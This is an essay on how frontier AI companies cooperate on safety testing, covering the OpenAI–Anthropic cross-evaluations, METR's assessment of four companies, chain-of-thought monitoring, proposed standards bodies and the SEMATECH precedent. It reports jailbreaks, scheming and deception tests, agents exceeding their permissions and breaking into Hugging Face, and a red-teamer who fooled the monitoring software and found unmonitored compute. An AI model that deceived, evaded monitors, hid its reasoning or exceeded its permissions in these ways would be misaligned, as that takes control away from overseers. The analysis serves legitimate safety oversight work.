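- Jailbreaks: OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in about 20 ways. The Claude models scored a little below o3 and o4-mini, but after checking many answers by hand, OpenAI attributed most of the gap to mistakes by its automatic grader. Claude's main weakness was a request put in the past tense, such as asking what tactics for promoting racism had worked in history.
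- Invented facts: The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in these tests. In a test about real people, o3 refused far less often and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made up more facts. The models could not search the web, which would have made the questions easy.
- Scheming: OpenAI placed the models in 13 artificial situations, 100 times each. In one of them, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a powerful tool, and then faced a task that the tool would make much easier. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and there was almost no overall difference between the two companies.

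Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models focused on misuse, flattery, sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, and o3 behaved most robustly. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with simulated misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* is somewhat more favorable to o4-mini, reporting that its results were in line overall with those of Anthropic's own models.

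The comparison between companies is weak evidence about which models were safer. OpenAI had designed many of its tests around the flaws of its own models, so those tests were likely to miss flaws that only Claude had. In one test, OpenAI sent Claude the same series of messages that people had devised to manipulate particular OpenAI models. OpenAI warned against drawing sweeping conclusions.

A better measure of the exercise's value is whether either company changed anything as a result. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings generally matched its existing research priorities. It had released its next model, GPT-5, before the findings came out, and it credited that model's improvements partly to its own new training technique. It found some of Anthropic's less conventional scenarios useful, including those on whistleblowing. The exercise therefore seems to have confirmed more than it revealed.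 That has some value, because a company may be too used to its own tests to see what they miss. But the models tested were already on sale, so the exercise could not have delayed their release.

OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said that collaboration between rival labs on safety testing was becoming more important as AI entered a "consequential" stage, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. But Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's special access shortly after the two companies' tests, following a dispute over terms of use.

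Companies can also do much of this testing without a partnership. In a later project, fellows in an Anthropic programme and researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company, tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 scenarios that forced them to choose between competing principles. The models often responded very differently, even when they came from the same company. Anthropic has also released Petri, a free tool that uses AI agents to simulate situations and audit how another model behaves in them. A formal exchange mainly offers access that outsiders can't get for themselves, such as access to models with fewer external safeguards. It could offer much more if it covered unreleased models.

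### METR assesses four companies

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, obtained that kind of access in early 2026. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan to regularly assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company as a whole, instead of testing one model shortly before release. METR would then combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

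In the pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared nonpublic information, such as how they used AI agents in their own work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a three-part assessment of what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether the companies would stop them.

METR measured the agents' ability with six sets of standard tests and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. The agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth.

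To judge the agents' motives, METR gathered incidents from public documents, private reports by the companies and its own tests. It found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken an egregious action to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment, which had made up a large part of the OpenAI–Anthropic exercise.

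A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) identifies the researcher as David Rein and lists some of the weaknesses he found, including cloud computing jobs that nobody monitored. But the monitoring software did not have access to Rein's notes, which were much like an AI agent's written reasoning. METR thought the software would have caught him almost immediately with that access.

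METR concluded that agents at the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running despite a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

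METR published these findings in May, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. The attack differed from the scenario METR had described, but the agents exceeded their permissions in pursuit of a hard task, as METR had said they routinely did. The pilot had identified a real danger, but OpenAI, one of the companies it assessed, still failed to prevent the attack.

The pilot also depended on the companies' goodwill, since they chose to take part and METR had to rely partly on what they told it about their training. Only Anthropic is known to have let a METR researcher test its monitoring from the inside. METR also says that AI companies give it free use of their models for its research. An evaluator that needs such help may be reluctant to anger the companies that provide it, though METR's conclusions were unflattering.

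The design solves one of the main problems in sharing between rivals. Google can show METR an unreleased model without showing it to OpenAI, and the public still gets an assessment that draws on both companies. The drawback is that the companies learn only the details of one another's problems that METR can publish.

### A joint paper on readable reasoning

In July 2025, researchers at five of the Forum's six members, all except Microsoft, published a paper with academics, nonprofits and the UK government's AI Security Institute about a safety method they feared losing. Many models reason in writing before they answer or act. Developers call this text the chain of thought, and an automated monitor can read it for signs that the model plans to misbehave. In the paper, Korbak and colleagues noted that models sometimes state such plans outright, with phrases like "Let's hack".

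The method works partly because of how most frontier models are built. Information moves upwards through a model's layers as it produces each word, and it can return to the lower layers only as written text. A long series of reasoning steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought. A model can often do easier tasks without writing out its reasoning, though it may still tend to do so. A harmful plan that needs little reasoning might never appear in the chain of thought, so finding no such plan there is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

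Korbak and colleagues described four ways in which developers could lose this window into their models:

- They could reward correct answers so heavily that the reasoning drifts away from ordinary language.
- They could train the reasoning itself to look acceptable, which may teach a model to leave out its real reasons.
- They could put the same pressure on the reasoning indirectly, for instance by rewarding final answers that look good.
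- They could build new kinds of models that reason internally without writing anything down.

The 2025 testing exercise had already shown that models differ in this respect. OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided deception-related words even as it deceived. In one example of o3's reasoning, though, strings of odd words such as "vantage" and "overshadow" surrounded a plain admission that it could write tests to pass.

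Korbak and colleagues asked developers to create standard measures of how readable a model's reasoning is, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If the reasoning became less readable during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. But they did not ask developers for a firm promise to keep reasoning readable. They thought it plausible that training a model's reasoning directly could make the model much safer, which would be worth some loss of readability. They wrote as individuals, so the paper did not commit their employers to anything.

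Some of the measurement work followed quickly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed measuring legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text includes the steps needed to reach the answer. The paper provides a prompt that lets any capable language model do the grading, so a company can use the measures cheaply and without revealing anything to its rivals.

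The record on keeping models' reasoning readable is mixed. In early 2026, METR found that the most advanced models at the four companies still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and the companies said they had not deliberately trained that reasoning to look legible. By September, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), OpenAI's model Astra was writing out its reasoning less often than earlier models did. OpenAI said that it had not intended this and that the model was not thinking in a hidden layer. Even if OpenAI is right, a monitor has less to read when a model writes down less, and the 2025 paper had warned about this kind of unintended loss.

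Although the companies gave up almost nothing by agreeing on the danger, keeping their models' reasoning readable could require a major sacrifice if a model that reasons internally turns out to be cheaper or more capable. They would then face the same prisoner's dilemma as in the wider AI race.

### What companies have shared and held back

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways frontier companies could work together directly, including developing common tests, sharing accounts of near misses, pooling computing power, building models together for safety research, and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. The three cases involve only the first of these, and only partly. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own tests on each other's models and did not develop common ones. The Forum's confidential exchanges may go further in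 sharing accounts of near misses.

In the three cases, the companies shared their findings about problems more readily than the means of fixing them. Anthropic told OpenAI that some of OpenAI's models were too helpful to people with harmful aims, and OpenAI then relied on its own training methods to fix the problem. Companies do publish some of their safety training research, such as Anthropic's work on making models safer by filtering their training data, and this may make up for some of what they don't share directly. But rivals usually have to work out the details that a published paper leaves out, and those details may be the most valuable part for a company in a hurry.

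The companies also let METR examine their unreleased models but didn't share them with one another, which is understandable because METR is a nonprofit that doesn't sell anything. As a result, researchers at rival companies, who know the most about how frontier models go wrong, usually can't examine a new model until its developer releases it. They could help sooner if an outside body employed some of them, or borrowed them under strict rules about what they could take back to their employers.

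## Which shared institutes and standards bodies have been proposed?

Several proposals would create an outside institute where researchers from rival companies could work together, and others would create a standards body to judge the companies' work. An institute needs money, skilled staff, computing power and models to study. If one frontier company stays out, the institute loses that company's contribution, but everyone can still use the institute's published work. A standards body can be much cheaper to run, but it needs a way to make companies comply.

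Research institutes and standards bodies should also hire differently, because employees on loan from the companies would help an institute but would be judging their own employers at a standards body.

The main designs compare as follows:

| Design | Who pays | Who does the work | Access to models | Who controls the results | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "CERN for AI" | Countries and companies | Pooled staff | Complete, for models it builds itself | Not settled | Nothing outside the project |
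| Alignment Project (UK) | Governments, companies and philanthropists | Outside researchers with grants | No known right of access | Depends on the grant | Nothing |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly industry | Its own experts, with federal agencies and laboratories | Up to 30 days before release | Not stated | At first nothing, later a test that models must pass before US release |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not announced | Not announced | Undecided | Not announced | Not announced |

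### A CERN for AI

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argued in late 2024 for a "CERN for AI", in which many countries and companies would pool their resources in one civilian project to develop advanced AI safely. CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that governments fund together because few of them could afford its particle accelerators alone. Brundage's proposal is the most ambitious of those made so far, since it would combine both research staff and computing power, and would cover capabilities as well as safety. If every leading company joined, they would stop racing one another and could take more time over safety. But each company would have to give up the business it is competing for, and any company that stayed out could pull ahead while the others were merging.

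A more modest version would share only the safety research. Brundage also co-wrote a 2023 paper, led by Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind, that described an international AI safety project modeled on CERN. Its researchers would get a great deal of computing power and access to the companies' advanced models. Ho and colleagues warned that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the most advanced systems, and that the companies might be unwilling to give outsiders enough access.

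Staffing looks manageable, since companies could lend people for a year or two. Access to models is harder to arrange. METR's pilot showed that four companies would let a small nonprofit examine their internal models, but a research institute would need much more access. Interpretability work, for example, usually requires the model's weights.

CERN is also an awkward precedent because its founding convention requires it to publish its results, and particle collisions are not a commercial product. Some of an alignment institute's discoveries would have commercial value, and others would be dangerous to publish. CERN has never had to settle which of its members may use a discovery, but an alignment institute would. If employees of three companies developed a training method together, the institute would need rules on which of those companies could use it and whether a fourth could too.

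Also in 2023, Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium that would share only evaluations. Its members, AI developers and outside evaluators, would coordinate their tests for risks to society as a whole. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were responding to what they saw as a narrow range of evaluators, a poor division of effort among them and perverse incentives. METR's dependence on the companies' goodwill shows how such incentives can arise. The consortium would also have helped developers coordinate their response when a test revealed a serious risk. Parts of the proposal have since come about separately, through the Forum's papers on testing and METR's assessment of four companies at once, but the coordinated response is still missing.

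Governments could also pay for the research. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for DARPA, the US military's research agency, to lead a programme on interpretability, on keeping AI systems under control and on making them harder to attack. Public funding avoids free riding, and a government has more reason than a company to consider harm to the public. But a federal grant does not give researchers access to a company's unreleased models.

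### The Alignment Project and Sequent

The Alignment Project, a research fund, is the closest existing equivalent to a joint alignment institute. The UK government's AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were among the first backers, alongside Canadian public bodies and several philanthropists. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million. By then the fund had awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, and planned a second round for the summer.

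The government-run fund is about three times the size of the Forum's AI Safety Fund. OpenAI alone contributed £5.6 million, more than half of what the Forum's fund has raised from all its donors. Companies may prefer to give to a government-run fund because nobody can easily accuse them of choosing their own examiners.

The Alignment Project pools money and some computing power, which Amazon provides as cloud credits. It does not pool research staff, so the companies' alignment teams still work separately. It also has no known right to give its researchers access to unreleased models. It is therefore best suited to theory and to experiments on publicly available models, and less suited to identifying current problems inside a company.

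Sequent, a nonprofit founded in 2026, is an alternative independent of both governments and frontier companies. Such a nonprofit can choose its own research questions and publish conclusions that companies dislike. But it has to raise its own money, and it can only ask companies for access to their models.

The UK's AI Security Institute has also begun to work on standards. In October, its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out a plan to develop good practice with AI companies, which could later feed into formal technical standards. The institute said it was not trying to impose requirements on developers. OpenAI backs another effort, Appia. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, Appia is meant to create a common technical language so that national and international institutions can trust one another's work.

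### What Hassabis proposed

The plan that has attracted the most attention came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July 2026, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called for an American standards body to test the most powerful models. Industry would pay for most of it, because large-scale testing takes a lot of computing power and the body would have to attract first-rate engineers. It would work like this:

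1. The body chooses a set of capability tests and a threshold on them. Any model that reaches the threshold counts as "frontier-class", and less capable models are exempt.
2. The developer voluntarily shares a frontier-class model up to 30 days before releasing it.
3. The body tests whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and looks for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is at stake.
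4. If the model turns out to have a critical flaw after its release, the developer works with the body to fix it.
5. Once the tests have proved reliable, passing them becomes a condition for releasing a frontier model in the US.

The companies would help write the tests at first. Later the body would develop its own and keep them secret, so that developers could not train their models to pass them. The tests would also check for good practices such as reasoning that people can read, which Korbak and colleagues had feared would be lost. Hassabis added that the body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier companies if the danger became serious enough, which might well require an antitrust exemption.

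In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted independent experts to hold most of the board's seats, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. By contrast, only member companies sit on the Frontier Model Forum's board. Hassabis hoped to have his proposed body running before the end of 2026.

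Recent events made a fixed procedure more attractive to the companies. In June, the US government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. After an experience like that, a company could easily prefer a 30-day test, even a strict one.

The timing of the tests is a serious weakness in Hassabis's plan. A company could use a dangerous model in its own research for months and would have no obligations to the body until it decided to release the model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so a test shortly before release would have come too late. The AI Security Institute warned more generally in October that risks were now emerging earlier, during development.

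### The FINRA model

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms and is funded by them. It is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members. Its power comes from federal law, which generally requires brokerages that deal with the public to join. FINRA can inspect, fine, suspend or expel its members, and an expelled firm can no longer do brokerage business with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A federal regulator also backs the American nuclear industry's self-regulator.

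Even with these powers, FINRA has a mixed reputation. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, described several complaints:

- Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of serving the firms that pay its bills ahead of the investors it is meant to protect.
- Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, said its fines were too low. Some large firms find it cheaper to pay one now and then than to follow the rules.
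- SLCG Economic Consulting studied FINRA's power to mark high-risk brokerages as "restricted". FINRA did not use it on a single firm in the first year, although SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it.

SLCG advises on lawsuits over investments, so it may be inclined to find fault with brokers and their regulator. Still, the gap between 13 and zero is hard to explain by differing opinions about borderline cases.

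An AI version of FINRA would also have a problem because of its small membership. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and can risk offending any one of them. If three companies paid equally for an AI standards body, a single angry member could take away a third of its budget by leaving. But a body with so few companies to watch could examine each one much more closely than FINRA can examine a typical brokerage.

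The proposal drew support from people who agree on little else. Kahn reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, while Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful" and Elon Musk thought it a good starting point. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser who has usually opposed regulating technology, preferred it to direct government regulation. Some of this agreement probably reflects how much the plan left open, since supporters of binding rules could look forward to the compulsory stage while opponents hoped it would never arrive. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety nonprofit, understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the tests compulsory.

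### How the federal plan stalled

Hassabis wanted a body under federal oversight, and for a while it seemed he might get one. Three days after his essay came out, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a body modeled on FINRA that the SEC would have overseen. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that such a body could be a reasonable answer to a real coordination problem, but that choosing the type of institution had never been the hard part.

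The White House got as far as drafting an executive order. The fullest public account of what happened next is in Chinese. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, summarised a September story by The Information for the financial news site Wallstreetcn. In this account, the order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed the idea. Stan put it down to a lack of support inside the administration. Both explanations could easily be true, since Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, mentions reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the plan. (Trump did sign a separate order on AI and cybersecurity, which, as CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* explained, put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats.)

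The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved. The three companies were already in discussions, which The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports began before Amodei's 12 September public call for coordination.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

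The three companies' tentative name for the result is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. 李 lists four functions that it would have:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors.

The rules on incidents could fill a gap left by the Forum's voluntary agreement. A duty to report unauthorised internet access would have covered what one OpenAI team saw in May 2026, but only if the people responsible for reporting it had learned of it.

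Testing is the function that has changed most since July. It was the body's main job in Hassabis's plan, but the working group behind the Authority has not decided whether the Authority should test models at all. The US Commerce Department already has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some members of the group doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up with frontier models and would like the Authority to add its own tests, but the group has not settled how the two would divide the work. An Authority that did no testing would be much cheaper, but it would have to rely on information from companies, auditors and CAISI. None of the reports describes a plan to pool the companies' researchers or computing power for safety research, so the Authority would not replace a joint institute.

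The group's scope is narrower than its name suggests. It does not expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open-source models, which anyone can download. The standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Leaving Meta out at first is odd, because its model broke into an outside organisation during a test in 2026, just as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did. Meta is probably left out because Zuckerberg opposes the project, and a voluntary body cannot evaluate a company that refuses.

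Some people in the industry worry that the Authority will become a barrier for smaller competitors, especially open-source developers, who would have little say in its standards. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who had complained of a cartel, accepted that AI needs guardrails. According to The Straits Times, his objection was about who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. The founders could partly address this objection by giving outsiders a majority on the board, as Hassabis suggested, but there are no reports on whether they intend to.

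The possible leaders would at least bring credibility. The working group has discussed Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's former science adviser, for the top positions. For scientific adviser, it has considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF and now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Barnes would bring unusual knowledge of how the companies' safeguards fail. Christiano knows the field just as well, but his tie to OpenAI would be a problem in a body meant to judge the company. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list, and some may no longer be under consideration.

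Much of this rests on unnamed sources, so it helps to separate what is known about the Authority by how firm it is:

- Confirmed: Hassabis published his proposal under his own name. OpenAI said on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on his idea.
- Reported from unnamed sources: the Authority's name, its four functions, the candidates to lead it, the absence of government oversight, and a launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.
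- Undecided or unknown: who can join, how much money it will have, whether it will test models, and what it can do to a company that breaks its rules.

The missing enforcement powers matter more than the other gaps. The Authority could copy FINRA's industry funding and rulebook, but FINRA also has a law that makes brokers join and a federal agency that supervises it, and the Authority would have neither. Its founders could partly make up for this with a contract in which each company agrees to pay a penalty or submit to an inspection if it breaks the rules. Customers, insurers or government buyers could also insist on models that meet the standards. Neither would bind a company that never signed up, and the reports mention no plan for either.

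### Where things stood in December 2026

As far as is publicly known, the three companies had not announced a launch by 6 December 2026. The White House had moved ahead with a different voluntary scheme, the accord that six companies signed in September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described it as a decision to stick with self-regulation. The accord originally had no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had now agreed to some. By 31 December, each company is to hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team to monitor safety. By the end of January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet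 to review compliance.

The White House published these dates, so they are official, unlike the plans for the Authority. But they are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The scheme also covers Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had helped to stop the earlier plan. But the companies will probably choose their auditors before the Authority exists to certify any. If the Authority later found an auditor unqualified, it would have to tell a founding member to start again.

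Congress was considering three much stronger bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, with a system for evaluating advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use, which would close the gap in Hassabis's plan. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models grow in capability. But most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, which Hashim and colleagues considered a very long wait at the current pace of AI. Even if Congress passed the bill quickly, the companies would spend most of 2027 and part of 2028 largely under standards they had agreed to themselves.

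## What did SEMATECH achieve, and does the comparison hold?

The AI companies have not built a shared research institute, but American chipmakers started one in 1987. SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", helped its members get better machines and probably let them spend less on research. It is a useful guide to how rivals can work together, but a much weaker guide to whether AI companies would do more safety research if they pooled it.

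### How the chipmakers set it up

In 1985 Japan overtook the United States as the world's largest producer of semiconductors. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, told a symposium that Japanese factories made two to three times as many wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, as American ones did with the same equipment (National Research Council, *The U.S. Experience*, 2003). Intel and most of the American industry lost a lot of money in 1986. Many people credited Japan's success partly to research projects that its companies and government had run together in the 1970s. In 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that the decline of American chipmaking could threaten national security.

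Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, responded by forming SEMATECH. A 1984 law had already loosened the antitrust limits on joint research. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, set out the main terms:

- Dues: each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million a year and a maximum of $15 million.
- Public money: the Defense Department contributed up to $100 million a year, about half the budget.
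- Staff: around 220 of the 400 technical staff were on loan from members. They worked at SEMATECH's site in Austin, Texas, for between 6 and 30 months.
- Limits: SEMATECH could not design or sell chips, and members remained free to do any research they liked on their own.
- Nationality: only American-owned companies could join. SEMATECH turned away the American subsidiary of a Japanese company in 1988.

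Lending staff was a good way to pass on what SEMATECH learned. Several executives said its technology spread most easily through personal contact. Staff loans could pass on the practical details of AI safety methods in the same way, but the UK's Alignment Project has no comparable system.

### The turn to equipment suppliers

SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house, mostly on building and running a model factory. It was to have two production lines, one using memory-chip technology from IBM and the other technology from AT&T. Moore recalled that this cost a great deal and achieved little at first. Some members had expected to receive next-generation technology, while others wanted joint research on manufacturing. The members also discovered that it was hard to improve mass production without running a factory at full volume.

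In 1989 an internal study found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, which might not survive on so few orders. So SEMATECH cut its work on manufacturing processes and started paying suppliers to improve their machines. By 1991 about 48% of its budget went to outside research, according to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress.

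Rivals found this work easier to share because they all bought machines from the same kinds of supplier. A more reliable machine helped every member, and none had to reveal its chip designs or exact manufacturing steps. One supplier, Silicon Valley Group, had been trying to develop 28 subsystems at once for a single machine because different chipmakers wanted different modifications. A SEMATECH team prioritized the requests and saved nine months, according to GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992). The first ten subsystems became the standard version.

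Members also learned that some of their secrets weren't worth keeping. Once they began to talk, they often found that they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems.

AI companies also share suppliers, such as Irregular, the testing firm involved in several of the 2026 incidents. A joint body could agree on checks for these suppliers, much as SEMATECH developed a standard procedure for validating new machines. Such checks might have prevented some of those incidents.

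### Who left and who stayed out

Some members left SEMATECH because of the new strategy. LSI Logic and Micron withdrew in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had strayed from developing processes for advanced chips and was giving money to equipment companies instead. LSI Logic and Harris told GAO that they had not received the returns they expected. These companies hadn't joined for the work that was easiest to share. An AI institute could lose members in the same way if it began with ambitious alignment research and then settled for common tests.

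Smaller chipmakers complained about the cost of joining. Dues had a minimum and a maximum, so a company with $50 million in sales would have paid 2% of its sales, while one with $3 billion paid 0.5%. GAO interviewed executives at ten companies outside the consortium, and most said their companies were too small to afford membership. The ten companies had generally benefited slightly or not at all, but half of the executives thought SEMATECH was helping the industry's competitive position at least moderately.

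SEMATECH had two ways of discouraging free riders. New members had to pay back dues for every year since its founding, so companies that waited to see whether it worked before joining did not save on dues. Suppliers that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. T.J. Rodgers, who ran the smaller chipmaker Cypress Semiconductor, objected in *Semiconductor subsidies tried and failed* that the government was paying for a delay that harmed dozens of American companies.

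SEMATECH dropped the one-year delay in 1991, partly because suppliers needed to sell worldwide to survive. Members kept only the right to order new machines first. The head of VLSI Research, an industry monitoring firm, warned that members might stop paying dues if outsiders got much the same benefits. A joint AI safety body would find this problem harder to solve, because withholding a fix from non-members for a year would leave the public exposed.

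The federal money was also controversial. In 1992 the White House was willing to fund commercial technology as long as it was generic enough to count as "precompetitive". Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) argued that SEMATECH's record should be a warning against such programmes. GAO was much more positive, but noted that the government had set no criteria for ending the funding.

Federal funding, which totaled about $850 million, ended in 1996 by mutual agreement. SEMATECH had begun to work with foreign chipmakers the year before and later admitted them as members. Its members went on to pay more than they had during the years of public support, according to Flamm and Wang's *SEMATECH Revisited*. Those payments are better evidence that they valued SEMATECH than anything they told Congress while asking for subsidies.

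### Did members do more research or less?

Irwin and Klenow tested two hypotheses about why members might value SEMATECH. Their "sharing" hypothesis was that members stopped paying separately for the same research, so their total research spending fell. Their "commitment" hypothesis was that SEMATECH got members to fund research with large spillovers that none of them would have paid for alone, so their total research spending rose.

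The difference depends on what Irwin and Klenow called effective research, meaning the research a company benefits from, whoever pays for it. For each member:

effective research = own research spending + (1 + λ) × θ × total dues from all members

Here λ is the number of dollars the government adds for each dollar of dues, and θ is the value to that member of a dollar of SEMATECH's research relative to a dollar of its own.

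Suppose 14 companies of equal size each pay 1% of their sales and the government matches it. The joint budget is then 28% of one company's sales. If θ is 0.1, SEMATECH's research is worth 2.8% of sales to each member. A member could cut its own research by 2.8% of sales, pay its 1% in dues, keep the same effective research and save 1.8%. Under the commitment hypothesis, total spending could rise by at most the 1% paid in dues.

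Irwin and Klenow tested this with the accounts of 71 American semiconductor companies from 1970 to 1993, including six of SEMATECH's 14 members. They compared research spending as a share of sales at members and non-members, allowing for each company's age, its usual and previous year's spending, and industry-wide conditions. Membership reduced that share by 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, which supported the sharing hypothesis. Using 1.4 points, they estimated that without SEMATECH, members would have spent about $300 million more on research in 1991, or about 9% of the industry's research spending.

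Members' research spending fell only relative to other companies'. Their average spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, but non-members' rose much more, from 7.4% to 11.3%. The result therefore depends on non-members being a good guide to what members would have done without SEMATECH. Irwin and Klenow also asked all 14 members about its effect. Of the five that replied, three said SEMATECH had not affected their total research spending and two said it had let them spend less.

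Flamm and Wang found serious mistakes in the study. Irwin and Klenow had swapped two sets of results and misplaced a decimal point. Correcting these mistakes, with the same data, gave a fall of about 1.5 percentage points when larger companies counted for more, but practically zero when all counted equally. Some of the 71 companies didn't make chips. Flamm and Wang removed unsuitable companies, added others and extended the data to 1998, but their estimates remained imprecise and varied with the method. They concluded, with strong reservations, that SEMATECH seemed to have reduced its members' research spending somewhat.

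They also argued that changes in spending can't show which hypothesis is right, because sharing can lead to more research. Suppose two companies each need to do the same preliminary work, costing 6, before starting their own project, which costs 3 and earns 8. Neither would start, since it would spend 9 to earn 8. If they split the preliminary work, each spends 6 to earn 8, and both go ahead. This eliminates duplication, but their total research spending rises from 0 to 12.

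Link, Teece and Finan's *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (1996) looked at individual projects instead, calculating members' returns on a sample that SEMATECH had completed by April 1993. It concluded that SEMATECH had advanced important technologies that companies could not have justified paying for outside a collaboration. This conclusion fits the commitment hypothesis better. But as Flamm and Wang pointed out, the study did not measure how members' own research changed or what society gained. A sample of completed projects may also leave out the worst failures.

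The two studies are compatible, because SEMATECH could have replaced some of its members' existing research and added some that they weren't doing. A third study, by John Horrigan, found some evidence that SEMATECH's technical announcements raised the share prices of both members and non-members, so part of the benefit probably spilled over to outsiders.

Evaluations like these are rare. Link and Finan (1997), in *Quantifying the private returns to collaborative research*, attributed this to a belief among consortium managers and member companies that evaluations would be cumbersome and lack rigour. SEMATECH later advertised an annual return of 540% for its members, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model*. That figure came from a SEMATECH strategist who was recommending the consortium's model to other industries, so it deserves much less weight than the independent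 studies.

### Why the industry's recovery proves little

American chipmakers regained a significant share of the world market after SEMATECH's founding. They also became better at making chips that worked. The table shows VLSI Research's estimates of the average percentage of chips on a wafer that passed their electrical test, as GAO reported them:

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
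| United States | 60 | 60 | 67 | 74 | 80 | 84 |
| Japan | 75 | 79 | 81 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Gap | 15 | 19 | 14 | 11 | 9 | 9 |

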